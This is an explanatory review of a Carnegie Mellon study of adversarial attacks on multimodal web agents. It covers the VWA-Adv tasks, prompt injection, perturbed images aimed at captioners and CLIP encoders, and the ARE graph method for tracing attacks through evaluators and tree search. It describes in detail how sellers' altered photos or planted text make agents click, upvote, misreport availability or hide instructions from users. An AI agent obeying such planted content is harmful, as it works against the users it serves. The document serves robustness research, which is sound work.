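# Adversarial attacks on multimodal web agents: Carnegie Mellon's Agent Robustness Evaluation

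## Web agents, the attacker and the 200 test tasks

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's request. Suppose a user asks one to find an item matching a description on an online marketplace, where a seller has altered the colours of a product photo too slightly for most people to notice. The altered photo makes the agent click the seller's item instead of the one that fits the description. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a run of this kind with an agent that used GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading version of GPT-4 from 2023. The agent also used a second, smaller model to describe pictures in words. The altered photo caused this smaller model to output the attacker's message instead of a description, and GPT-4V acted on the message.

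Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote 200 test tasks and attacked agents that ran on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Changing a single image achieved the attacker's goal in up to 67% of tasks. All four models are now more than two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, while the design of the test remains more useful.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* first appeared in June 2024 under another title. A revision in December 2024 added a sixth author, Rishi Shah, and Agent Robustness Evaluation, a method for tracing an attack through the parts of an agent. The team gave a talk on the paper at a NeurIPS workshop on open-world agents, in *Oral session 2* (2024). The machine learning conference ICLR accepted it as a poster in 2025.

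### What a web agent reads and what it returns

The websites and the basic agent design come from *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Carnegie Mellon paper. Its benchmark has 910 tasks on three simulated sites: a classifieds site with 65,955 listings, a shop with product data from Amazon, and a Reddit-style forum with 31,464 posts. The researchers host the sites themselves, so the pages don't change over time as real ones do, and no real shoppers are harmed. Every task depends on pictures. For instance, a user may want a green polo shirt when the text of the listing never mentions green.

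In the notation of Koh and colleagues, the site is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>* at step *t*, the agent gets an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* of part of that state, and the agent then takes an action *a<sub>t</sub>* that moves the site to *s<sub>t+1</sub>*. The observation includes the addresses of the open tabs, a screenshot of the current page and a text version of the page. Before the agent gets the screenshot, a script draws a numbered box around every element that a visitor could click or type into, a method called Set-of-Marks. A captioner, which is a model that turns images into text, describes each image on the page, and its captions go into the text version. About a quarter of the users' requests also contain an image.

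The policy model, the language model that chooses the agent's next action, takes all of this as input and writes some reasoning followed by one action. Koh and colleagues allow twelve kinds of action, including click, type, scroll, go back and stop. To open a listing, the model writes something like `click [31]`, using the listing's number from the screenshot, so it doesn't have to work out where the listing is on the screen. The loop repeats on the new page until the model writes "stop", with an answer if the user asked for one.

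Captions helped web agents in 2024, even those that also received screenshots. Koh and colleagues found that captions raised the success rate of GPT-4 without screenshots from 7.25% to 12.75%. For GPT-4V, which did receive screenshots, Wu and colleagues found that removing the captioner lowered the success rate with no attack from 82% to 60% on the tasks they had selected. There was therefore good reason to keep the captioner, but it meant that a seller's photo reached the policy model twice, as pixels in the screenshot and as words in the caption.

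### A small change to one small picture

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Wu and colleagues trace the idea to two papers from 2013, and the early work dealt with programs that sort images into categories. A photo 180 pixels square holds 97,200 colour values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Small changes that achieve nothing individually can add up to a very different output if the attacker shifts every value in whichever direction favours their chosen output, while the photo looks much the same to a person.

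The attacker in these experiments may move each colour value by at most 16 of 256 levels. Values in an ordinary digital image run from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. If *x* is the original photo and *x′* the altered one, on a scale where the full range is 1, the rule is

max<sub>i</sub> |*x′<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*| ≤ 16/256.

The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every value in the photo by the full amount. Researchers commonly treat this limit as the threshold for a change that people do not notice, but it is a rough convention. Speckle of sixteen levels can be visible on a plain white background if someone looks closely.

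On the test pages, the seller's photo fills less than 5% of the screenshot's pixels, and about 95% of the screenshot stays exactly as it was. This figure is easy to confuse with the limit on how strongly the seller may alter the photo, partly because that limit, 16 out of 256, is about 6%. The seller may change the whole photo, but only slightly.

### The attacker

The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller with a listing or a forum member with a post. They control only their own content, not the request given to the agent, the agent's prompts or parameters, other people's listings or the site's layout. They want a particular outcome, so merely confusing the agent does not count as success.

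Wu and colleagues consider two forms of access. With text access, the attacker adds one piece of text to their own listing or post. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's surroundings that it reads as an instruction. With image access, the attacker only alters one image, called the trigger image, within the 16-level limit.

Text is simpler to use in an attack, but anyone who opens the listing can read it, and a seller would struggle to explain a sentence that gives orders to AI agents. An altered photo still looks like a photo, and a seller who is caught with one can say the camera caused the changes. Wu and colleagues therefore ask other researchers to concentrate on image access. Under the rules, the attacker can study the agent's models but can't change them. Anyone could download the captioner, and the strongest image attacks depended on that.

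An image classifier is much easier to attack, because the attacker controls the whole input and needs only one wrong label. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot, or get it to break its safety rules, writes nearly the entire prompt and can aim for a known reply. The seller controls only one small picture on a page full of other people's content, and the title and price next to it may contradict the picture's false information. The seller doesn't know what the user asked for and can't simply aim for a fixed output like `click [31]`, because the numbering depends on the page. The false information must also still influence the agent after captioning, reasoning and, in some designs, a check by another model.

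The attacker does have some advantages. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent with more parts has more places to attack. The seller can also take as long as needed to prepare the photo, then leave it up for every agent that views it.

### How Wu and colleagues built the tasks

The 200 tasks are called VWA-Adv. For each one, the researchers drew a task from VisualWebArena and ran the best agent from Koh and colleagues on it, which used GPT-4V. If the agent failed, they drew another task. If it succeeded, they randomly picked an image or piece of text that the agent had seen along the way as the trigger. They then used a template to write an adversarial goal whose success test differed from the test for the user's goal. They also wrote a function that takes the final state of the site, plus the agent's answer if there is one, and returns 1 if the attacker's goal was achieved and 0 otherwise.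 Finally, they moved the agent's starting point from the homepage to the page with the trigger.

Fifteen of the templates are for illusioning, an attack that makes the agent treat something false about the page as true. The falsehood can be about what the picture shows, such as the colour of a motorbike or the number of people in a scene, or about details written elsewhere on the page, such as the price, the seller's name, the mileage of a used car or the item's rank in a list. In one case the attacker wanted the agent to believe that a jet ski listed at $3,500 cost $500 and was the cheapest item on the page. An agent asked for the cheapest item would then pick the jet ski while still trying to do what the user wanted.

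The other ten templates are for goal misdirection, where the agent pursues a different goal from the user's. In one attack text, the attacker tells an agent that is looking for a motorcycle to "give them this one regardless of the other requirements". In others, the attacker wants the agent to upvote the attacker's post, put the item in the cart, fill a comment with emojis, or tell the user that the product is no longer available. Two templates reverse the user's request. The agent should offer a higher price if the user wants to offer a lower one, and leave a positive comment if the user wants to leave a negative one.

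Most of the automatic checks are simple functions that look for the target product in the shopping cart, compare the final page's address with the target address, or search the agent's answer for particular words. For text that the agent has submitted in a form, GPT-4 judges whether it matches the target closely enough. Because the checks apply to the end of a run, an agent can achieve both the user's goal and the attacker's, or neither. It might upvote the attacker's post and then complete the user's errand, as some attack texts ask it to do. The attack success rate (the share of tasks in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal) and the benign success rate (the share in which it achieves the user's goal, in separate runs with no attack) therefore need not add up to 100%.

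### What these choices do to the numbers

Every attack success rate on VWA-Adv assumes that the agent has reached the trigger. Wu and colleagues argue that the rate would be meaningless otherwise, which is true when comparing agents. But a real seller can't be sure that an agent will see the listing that contains the trigger. If, hypothetically, one shopping agent in ten came across it, a 60% success rate in the test would amount to 6% of shopping trips. That could still be a lot of trips for a popular listing, but a figure like 67% is not an estimate of how often a web agent would fall victim in ordinary use.

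The best agent that Koh and colleagues tested solved 16.4% of VisualWebArena tasks, while seven college students solved 88.7% of a sample of 230. VWA-Adv uses only tasks that the agent could solve, which is why GPT-4V with a captioner has a benign success rate of 82% there. That figure overstates what agents could do in early 2024 by a factor of five.

Choosing tasks based on GPT-4V's successes also biases the comparison between models. With a captioner and no attack, GPT-4o reached 74%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 62% and Claude 3 Opus 61%. The selection probably accounts for some of those gaps, so the figures should not be used to rank the four models.

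Agents have since become much better at VisualWebArena. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, measured a 52.8% success rate for an agent running GPT-5. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *PANDO*, reached 58.3% on all 910 tasks with an agent that stores and reuses routines from earlier tasks. Both results date from the spring of 2026, before the strongest current models, so agents can now do at least this well. For an agent at this level, VWA-Adv covers mostly the easy end of the benchmark. A low attack success rate on VWA-Adv would be evidence that such an agent resists attacks on short, simple tasks, but it would not show whether the agent resists them on the longer ones that 2024 agents could not finish.

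Changes left over from earlier tasks can also affect reruns of the 200 tasks, because VisualWebArena does not reset its sites between tasks, as Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro*. Their own benchmark restores each of its 20 applications to a fixed starting state before every task. Resetting matters more for adversarial tasks than for ordinary ones, because many of the attacker's goals involve a lasting change to the site. If an agent puts the attacker's product in the cart and nobody removes it, a later check for the same product could return 1 for an attack that failed.

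## Experiments attacking the model that chooses the actions

An attacker can reach the policy model only through its inputs, which in these agents were the page's text, the captions and the screenshot. Wu and colleagues tried text prompt injection, an attack on the captioner, and an attack that uses public image encoders as stand-ins for closed models.

### Text prompt injection

Text prompt injection requires no computation and no access to any model's parameters. Wu and colleagues chose the wording that worked best against GPT-4V. When they used it on a GPT-4o agent without a captioner, the agent achieved the attacker's goal in 40% of tasks. Wording tuned to GPT-4o might have succeeded more often.

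The users' requests all depended on pictures, yet a single added passage was often enough to override what the screenshot showed. The 40% figure is also a useful baseline for the image attacks. An altered photo that works about as often gives a seller roughly the same power as writing orders on the page, but human visitors can't read the orders in the photo.

### The captioner attack

Because the captioner is public, an attacker can calculate how likely it is to output a particular text for a particular photo, and how that likelihood would change if one colour value in the photo went up or down slightly. The captioner attack searches for the alteration that solves

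maximise log *π*(*z* | *x* + *δ*), subject to max<sub>i</sub> |*δ<sub>i</sub>*| ≤ *ε*.

Here *δ* is the list of changes to the colour values of the original photo *x*, so *x* + *δ* is the altered photo. *π*(*z* | *x* + *δ*) is the probability that the captioner, given the altered photo, outputs *z*, the caption the attacker wants. The limit *ε* is 16/256, as before. A captioner writes its text piece by piece, so the probability of a caption is a product of many factors. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to work with, and the same photo maximises both the probability and its logarithm.

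Wu and colleagues solve this with projected gradient descent, a standard technique. The gradient measures how much a small change to each colour value would raise or lower the objective. The algorithm repeatedly moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the objective, then pulls back any that have passed the limit.

The texts differ by type of attack. For illusioning, many look like ordinary captions with one wrong fact, such as the colour of a vehicle. A photo can't show a price, a mileage or a position in a list, so for these the caption adds a remark that contradicts the page. For goal misdirection, the texts are emphatic orders. Some list what the agent should do for different kinds of user request, and some include an instruction not to mention the message. Captions don't normally look like this, yet the captioner reproduced the attacker's text word for word in 11 of the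 12 examples that Wu and colleagues list. With a GPT-4o agent, 92% of the captions would have led a perfectly obedient policy model to the attacker's goal.

In the June 2024 version of the paper, the captioner attack succeeded in 75% of illusioning tasks and 57% of misdirection tasks on GPT-4V, compared with 48% and 11% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o was thus about a third less vulnerable to false facts and about four fifths less vulnerable to planted instructions. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give instructions from untrusted sources less weight than the user's. That would fit the smaller drop for false facts, since a caption that gives the wrong colour contains no instruction to discount.

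The ICLR version of February 2025 gives one success rate per agent: 67% for GPT-4V with the open captioner, which is the paper's headline figure, and 31% for GPT-4o with the same captioner. Both are lower than the illusioning rates from June. The likely reason is that the later version pools the two types of task, and the numbers allow a check. If a share *p* of the tasks are illusioning tasks, the pooled rate for GPT-4V should be

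75*p* + 57(1 − *p*) = 67,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.56. For GPT-4o the equation is 48*p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 31, and *p* ≈ 0.54. Two quite different pairs of results imply nearly the same mix, about 110 illusioning tasks out of 200. It is hard to see why they would agree so well without pooling. The lower figures are therefore no sign that the attack had become weaker or the agents safer between the two versions.

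The captioner attack on GPT-4o succeeded 31% of the time, fairly close to the 40% for text injection. The open captioner let a seller who could only alter a photo succeed more than three-quarters as often as one who could write on the page.

### When the caption contradicts the picture

In the June 2024 version, Wu and colleagues also showed GPT-4V each altered photo without the captioner's output and asked for a description. GPT-4V described the photo correctly in 95% of cases and never gave the attacker's caption. The alterations therefore changed the captioner's descriptions but had little effect on GPT-4V's. Inside the agent, GPT-4V received both the photo and the false caption, and it usually acted on the caption.

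This doesn't prove that GPT-4V trusts words over pictures in general. The photo filled the whole input in the description test but less than 5% of the agent's screenshot, where GPT-4V may have seen it less well. Also, a photo couldn't contradict many of the attacker's messages, such as a claim about a jet ski's price or an order to upvote a post. The clearest cases of GPT-4V trusting the caption over the picture are the illusioning tasks about visible features such as colour, shape or number of objects.

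Later research on contradictory inputs helps explain how a model that sees correctly can still act on a false caption. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, model the choice as a weighing of evidence from the picture, evidence from the text and the model's prior beliefs. They separate the strength of each piece of evidence from the weight the model gives to that kind of evidence. A model that gives more weight to visual evidence can therefore still follow the text when the picture provides only weak evidence. A thumbnail next to a plain sentence on a crowded page would be such a case, although this extrapolates from their results to web agents.

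The preference also varies a lot between models. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested open models on documents whose text contradicted an image, using pairs of conflicts to separate a preference for text or image from a bias toward one of the two answers. LLaVA-0.5B consistently followed the text in 56.5% of pairs and the image in 15.6%, while InternVL3 consistently followed the text in 15.2% and the image in 52.0%. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that some models could not report what a caption said when the image disagreed with it.

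A model's prior knowledge also affects which evidence it follows. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that when the evidence contradicted facts that models had learned in training, their usual bias towards text often became a bias towards images. When there were several pieces of evidence, their order could also change which one the model followed. So although GPT-4V tended to follow captions in this particular agent, a newer policy model could well follow the image instead.

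### The CLIP attack

Without an open captioner, the attacker cannot maximise a caption's probability. The companies that made GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus sold access to them without publishing their parameters. The CLIP attack therefore alters the photo to mislead public models and relies on the altered photo also misleading the closed ones.

CLIP is a family of models that OpenAI first released in 2021. Each has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a piece of text into lists of numbers of equal length. OpenAI trained the encoders together on pictures with their captions, so that a picture and a text that fits it get similar lists. Wu and colleagues attack four CLIP models at once with the objective

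maximise Σ<sub>*i*=1…*N*</sub> [cos(*E<sub>x</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup>(*x* + *δ*), *E<sub>y</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup>(*z*)) − cos(*E<sub>x</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup>(*x* + *δ*), *E<sub>y</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup>(*z*<sup>−</sup>))],

again subject to max<sub>i</sub> |*δ<sub>i</sub>*| ≤ *ε*. *N* is the number of CLIP models, here four, and *i* counts through them. *E<sub>x</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup> is the image encoder of model *i* and *E<sub>y</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup> its text encoder. The symbols *x*, *δ* and *ε* mean the same as in the captioner attack. The text *z* is the false description that the attacker wants, and *z*<sup>−</sup>, the negative text, describes something the attacker wants the encoders to stop seeing. The function cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

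The first term rewards an altered photo that matches the false description, and the second penalises one that still matches the negative text. To falsify an object's colour, for example, the attacker can name the real colour in the negative text. The descriptions are short and plain, usually a few words about an object, its colour, a setting or the number of people. They contain no instructions like those in the captioner attack.

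Wu and colleagues tried the CLIP attack on agents with no captions and on self-captioning agents, in which the main language model writes the image captions. In the June 2024 version, the attack succeeded in 12 to 21% of illusioning tasks without captions, depending on the model, and in 26 to 43% with self-captioning. In the ICLR version, self-captioning raised the pooled success rate for GPT-4o from 10% to 19%, probably because the model then processes each photo separately instead of as a small part of a screenshot. Of the captions that GPT-4o wrote, 38% contained the attacker's false description, so about half of the false captions led to a successful attack.

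Almost all of these successes seem to come from illusioning. If misdirection never succeeded and illusioning tasks made up 55% of the total, pooled rates of 10% and 19% would mean illusioning rates of about 18% and 35%, both within the ranges from June 2024. *MELON* (2025), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, supports this reading. It reports that purely image-based misdirection on VWA-Adv worked only 1% of the time on GPT-4o, and it leaves the benchmark out of its evaluation for that reason. This was presumably the CLIP attack, since the captioner attack had reached 11%. The low rate makes sense because an attack can make a photo resemble a picture of a red chair, but no picture looks like an order to leave a comment.

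*AgentTypo* (2025), another group's paper about hiding readable text in images, reran two of the attacks on self-captioning agents for comparison. The CLIP attack succeeded 22% of the time on GPT-4V, 23% on GPT-4o, 12% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 14% on Claude 3 Opus. The GPT-4o result is close to the 19% that Wu and colleagues reported. Text injection with the original wording succeeded only 5% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 40% in the original experiment.

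*AgentTypo* counts 77 tasks instead of 200 and credits an attack only if three separate trials all succeed, which should lower every rate. But the CLIP attack's rate did not fall under the same rule, so the stricter counting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The agent in the original text experiment also had no captions, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between the two experiments. Until someone compares the set-ups directly, the 40% is less reliable than the 19%.

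### What limits the CLIP attack

Wu and colleagues measured how often GPT-4V, shown an altered photo, wrote a caption equivalent to the false description. The attack worked best when they optimised the photo at 180 pixels, and worse at higher resolutions. They attribute this to the greater number of colour values that the attacker can adjust at higher resolutions, which leads to changes that exploit quirks of the four CLIP models but don't affect other models. The resolution at which GPT-4V later received the photo made little difference, so resizing uploaded pictures would probably not stop the attack.

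By the same measure, the full method succeeded for 71% of photos. Without the negative text, the rate fell to 46%. Attacking one CLIP model instead of four reduced it further, to between 9% and 31% depending on the model. A change that misleads four encoders at once is more likely to exploit something that other image-reading models share. But the need for several encoders may be specific to this optimisation method. *V-Attack* (2025) describes an attack that used a single CLIP model and did better in captioning and question-answering tests than a method closely related to Wu and colleagues'.

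The attack succeeded 71% of the time at changing captions, but only 12 to 21% of the time in agents without captions. To find out why the rates differed, Wu and colleagues built a simpler test. They put four pictures on a blank background, an altered one followed by three unaltered pictures of other items, and asked the model to choose the first picture that matched the false description. They varied the size of the pictures and of the whole screenshot, and in half of the conditions they added text describing the original pictures. The table gives the attack success rates, with screen shares calculated on the assumption that pictures and screenshots are square.

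| Picture and screenshot size (pixels) | Picture's share of the screen | Without other text | With truthful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 in 2,048 | 0.4% | 29% | 13% |
| 256 in 2,048 | 1.6% | 40% | 33% |
| 128 in 512 | 6.3% | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 512 | 25% | 55% | 38% |

Truthful text lowered the success rate at every size, by between 7 and 23 percentage points. Larger pictures helped the attacker, whether or not there was other text. The number of pixels in the picture seems to matter as well as its share of the screen. With truthful text, a 256-pixel picture in the large screenshot did better than a 128-pixel picture in the small one, although it took up a quarter as large a share of the screen.

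A model that picked one of the four pictures at random would be right 25% of the time, so 29% for the smallest picture may be little better than chance. The comparison between conditions is more informative than any single figure. It suggests that the attack would be more dangerous where one picture fills much of the screen and has little text around it. Wu and colleagues give mobile apps as a likely example.

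### Benign success and vulnerability

Captions raised GPT-4V's benign success rate from 60% to 82%, but they also exposed it to the strongest image attack. An attacker succeeded in 75% of illusioning tasks when the agent used the open captioner, compared with at most 21% for the best available image attack when it had no captions. A developer in 2024 who removed the captioner for safety would have lost more than a quarter of the tasks the agent could complete.

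Wu and colleagues found the same tendency across the four models and the different set-ups, with higher benign success rates generally accompanying higher attack success rates. Part of this correlation is almost unavoidable, because an agent needs the same skills to put the attacker's product in a cart as it needs to buy the product the user asked for. Captions add to the correlation because they help both the agent and the attacker.

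Capability and robustness were only loosely related even in 2024. With the open captioner, GPT-4o's benign success rate was only 8 percentage points below GPT-4V's, on tasks that favoured GPT-4V, but attacks on it succeeded less than half as often. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) analysed a large public competition in which people attacked AI agents. It found minimal correlation between an agent's robustness and its model's capability, size or computing budget. On that evidence, a more capable model isn't necessarily safer or more vulnerable.

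## The graph method, and tests of agents that check their own work

An attack success rate for a whole agent does not show which component failed. The captioner attack on GPT-4o failed in 69% of tasks, either because the captioner did not produce the false caption from the altered photo or because the policy model did not act on it. Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE) separates these cases by giving a number to each connection inside the agent. Wu and colleagues applied it to the agents described so far and to two that are more elaborate, in which another model judges the policy model's work.

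### How ARE scores a connection

The method first represents the agent as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). One node stands for everything the agent observes on the site and another for the end of the run. Every other node is a component, such as the captioner or the policy model. An edge from one component to another means the second takes the first's output as input.

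Each output *c* that passes along an edge then gets a score, its adversarial influence AdvIn(*c*). Wu and colleagues define this as the tightest upper bound on the expected attack success rate once that output has passed, provided the attacker interferes with nothing downstream. They assume the site always responds the same way, so the score is either 0 or 1. A caption scores 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal. An action scores 1 if it leads to that goal, and an observation scores 1 if it comes from a part of the page that the attacker can alter.

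The edge weight λ(*e*) is the expected value of these scores:

λ(*e*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p<sub>e</sub>*(*c*) · AdvIn(*c*),

where *p<sub>e</sub>*(*c*) is the probability that edge *e* carries output *c* when the agent runs under attack.

Suppose that 80% of captions would lead to the attacker's goal if the policy model followed them, and that the policy model follows half of these. The edge from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because it counts every caption that could succeed, including those the policy model doesn't follow. The edge leaving the policy model has a weight of 0.4, because only 40% of runs contain actions that serve the attacker. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how much the policy model protects the agent.

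In the real captioner attack on GPT-4o, the weight fell from 0.92 before the policy model to 0.31 after it, so GPT-4o followed about a third of the bad captions. In the self-captioning agent under the CLIP attack, the weight fell by half, from 0.38 to 0.19. This difference may reflect the attacks' different messages rather than greater trust in GPT-4o's own captions, because the CLIP attack succeeded almost only with false facts, while the captioner figure also covers orders. If the 92% applied equally to both types of task, the success rates from June 2024 (48% for illusioning and 11% for misdirection) mean that GPT-4o followed about 52% of the captioner attack's false facts and 12% of its orders. GPT-4o therefore seems to have believed false facts about equally often from either captioner.

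The figure of one half may also be slightly too high, because the altered photo reached the self-captioning agent's policy model through the screenshot too. That route alone had produced a 10% success rate in the agent without captions, so some of the 19% may have come from tasks with a correct caption.

### Reusing a weight, and skipping a branch

A weight depends on the upstream components, which determine how often each output occurs, and on a hypothetical worst case downstream, not on the components that actually come next. A developer who keeps the captioner but replaces GPT-4o with another policy model can therefore keep the 0.92 and measure only what follows. Wu and colleagues reuse the 0.38 in this way to set an upper bound for a defence that relies on GPT-4o's captions.

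The worst case accounts for the rest of the agent but not for other possible attacks, so a better attack on the same captioner would raise the weight. Wu and colleagues say their attacks give only a lower bound on the risk.

Some agents run certain components only when they need them. If an agent skips a branch, nothing passes along that branch's edges, so ARE counts them as 0. For example, if an agent accepts its first attempt 40% of the time, it makes a second attempt the other 60% of the time, so no edge into the second attempt can have a weight above 0.6.

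### The reflexion agent

In a reflexion agent, an evaluator reads the record of a finished attempt and judges whether it met the user's goal. If not, the evaluator writes advice, and the policy model tries again with this advice in its input. Wu and colleagues allowed two attempts and used GPT-4o with the open captioner, partly to limit costs.

The researchers gave each component either the ordinary captions or the false ones from the attacked captioner, and did not design a new attack on the evaluator. The evaluator counts as attacked if it reads the false captions and clean if it reads the ordinary ones. In a real agent, one captioner would probably serve both components, so a developer who adds an evaluator should expect the attack to reach both. To keep the evaluator clean, the developer would have to give it a description of the pictures that the seller's photo can't corrupt.

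With a clean evaluator, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 25%. The first attempt still achieved the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. The evaluator accepted these attempts in 18% of all tasks and rejected them in 13%. None of its advice favoured the attacker, but the policy model still read the false captions on its second attempt and achieved the attacker's goal in another 7% of tasks. So in at least 6% of tasks, the first attempt achieved the attacker's goal and the second did not.

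This sum leaves out the harm done by rejected attempts. If the first attempt ends on the attacker's product page, the agent can go back and choose another product, but an upvote or a posted comment stays on a real site after the evaluator rejects the attempt. Counting every task in which either attempt achieved the attacker's goal would give a rate of at least 31%, no better than without an evaluator.

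When both components read the false captions, the attack's success rate rose to 36%. Bad first attempts that the evaluator accepted made up 21 points of this, and second attempts made up the other 15. The evaluator also rejected some harmless first attempts and wrote advice that would lead to the attacker's goal if the policy model followed it. Such advice appeared in 6% of tasks, so it can explain at most 6 of those 15 points. In the rest, the policy model presumably followed the false caption when it read the caption again.

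When only the evaluator received false captions, the attacker still succeeded in 8% of tasks. The evaluator wrote harmful advice in 9%, so the policy model followed nearly all of it, whereas it followed about a third of the bad captions. The numbers are small, about 16 successes from 18 pieces of harmful advice, and these messages had already worked on one model. But it makes sense for a policy model to rely more on its own evaluator than on a stranger's listing, and an attacker who can influence the evaluator benefits from that reliance.

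### The tree search agent

A tree search agent considers several actions at each step. In this experiment, the policy model proposed up to three different actions, a value function scored them, and the search picked one without looking more than one step ahead. Wu and colleagues again attacked a component by giving it false captions. The table shows the attack success rates for both designs.

| Components that read false captions | Reflexion agent | Tree search agent |
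|---|---|---|
| Policy model, with no evaluator or value function | 31% | 31% |
| Policy model only | 25% | 26% |
| Policy model and evaluator or value function | 36% | 38% |
| Evaluator or value function only | 8% | 8% |

A clean value function usually gives higher scores to actions that fit the user's request, so the agent can avoid a harmful first choice if the policy model has also proposed a good alternative. An attacked value function gives higher scores to the harmful action instead. If it scores that action highest, an agent using search can take it even when it was only the policy model's second or third proposal, whereas without search it would have to be the first.

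This also explains how the attack could work through the value function alone. The policy model read true captions, but the search required it to propose alternative actions that it would not otherwise have taken. Some of these happened to serve the attacker's goal, and the false captions made the value function prefer them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the more an agent explores, the more an attacker can exploit it.

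The paper's graph gives a weight of 0 to the edge from the clean policy model to the attacked value function. By the paper's own definition, the weight should be at least 0.08, because the value function can choose only from the proposals it receives, and in at least 8% of tasks those must have included an action that served the attacker. A weight of 0 would make sense for a policy model that passes on a single good action, but it hides a real weakness in one that passes on a list.

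### Whether the differences could be chance

Wu and colleagues give these rates without confidence intervals. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, indicates how much chance could matter. If two agents each attempt 200 tasks independently, with attack success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the standard error of the difference is

√{[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / 200}.

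The standard error of the difference between 31% and 36% is about 4.7 percentage points, so the 5-point increase is 1.1 standard errors. The tree search agent's 7-point increase is 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually look for about 2 before they treat a difference as more than chance.

The evidence is stronger for the gap between a clean and an attacked evaluator (11 points, or 2.4 standard errors) and between a clean and an attacked value function (12 points, or 2.6 standard errors). So it is fairly clear that these components help less, or do harm, when they read false captions, but less clear that an agent with an attacked evaluator does worse than one with no evaluator.

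The agents attempted the same tasks, though, so a paired test, which compares the outcomes task by task, could be more sensitive. Suppose the base agent's runs were also used as the reflexion agent's first attempts, which would explain why both have a rate of 31%. The attacked evaluator then rejected about 20 first attempts that had served the attacker, while about 30 second attempts served the attacker. If these were all different tasks, 30 outcomes got worse and 20 got better, a difference of 1.4 standard errors. If the 20 rejected tasks were all among the 30, 10 outcomes got worse and none got better, a difference of 3.2 standard errors. The published rates do not show how many tasks the two groups share.

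Wu and colleagues also express the changes in relative terms, but not consistently, so the absolute rates are safer to use. The increase for the attacked reflexion agent is 15% in their abstract and 20% in their introduction, while the rounded rates of 31% and 36% imply 16%. The decreases for the clean versions are 22% and 17% in the workshop abstract, compared with 19% and 16% from the rounded rates.

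### Does more computation make an agent less robust?

Reflexion and tree search both use inference-time compute, meaning extra computation while the agent is working. Wu and colleagues conclude that such methods reduce robustness in the worst case. Their evidence is the increases of 5 and 7 points, from two agent designs that both ran on GPT-4o.

OpenAI researchers found mostly the opposite when a single model reasoned for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, without training them against the attacks. In one test, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained both the right answer and planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". More reasoning lowered the attacker's success rate. It also helped an image-reading version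 of o1 classify adversarial pictures correctly. But when it was debatable whether an answer would break the rules, attackers could often find a wording that worked however long the model reasoned. In some other tests, a little extra reasoning made the attack more successful before further reasoning made it less so.

These results are compatible with Carnegie Mellon's. A model that reasons for longer still works on the same input, whereas adding an evaluator means another component reads the seller's content and passes its conclusions to a policy model that tends to trust them. The two tests also used different kinds of planted text. OpenAI's test page contained a planted instruction, and the rest of the page stayed true. A model can work out that such an instruction is irrelevant to the user's question, but it is harder to recognise that a caption gives a false colour when the only contrary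 evidence is a thumbnail.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, but only if the reasoning stayed hidden from the attacker. When the attacker could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. They add that hidden reasoning can remain vulnerable in models that use tools while they reason, which is close to what a web agent does.

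Extra computation therefore seems to help when it gives a model more time to apply a clear rule, but it can do harm if it adds a component that the attacker can influence. A developer who adds an evaluator would do better to check which parts of the page it reads than how much computation it uses.

### Two other ways to find the weak component

ARE requires an attack, an attacker's goal and a way to check for success. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, need none of these, because they measure how much a change in one component's output changes the output of another. For an edge from component *i* to component *j*, the sensitivity is

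σ<sub>*ij*</sub> = average of (change in *j*'s output ÷ change in *i*'s output),

taken over pairs of runs in which *i*'s output differs and *j*'s other inputs stay the same. The measure of change depends on the type of output. A category counts as 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes, while for text a separate model estimates how far the meaning has moved. An edge with a sensitivity above 1 amplifies changes, and one below 1 absorbs them.

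Sensitivities can be multiplied along a path. In a company's conversational AI system, one path runs from the component that rewrites the user's query, through search and planning, to the component that writes the reply. Multiplying the sensitivities along it gives 1.128 × 0.295 × 1.069 ≈ 0.356, close to the 0.366 that Nilayam and Nayak measured for the whole path. ARE's weights can't be multiplied this way because each one already includes the effects of everything upstream.

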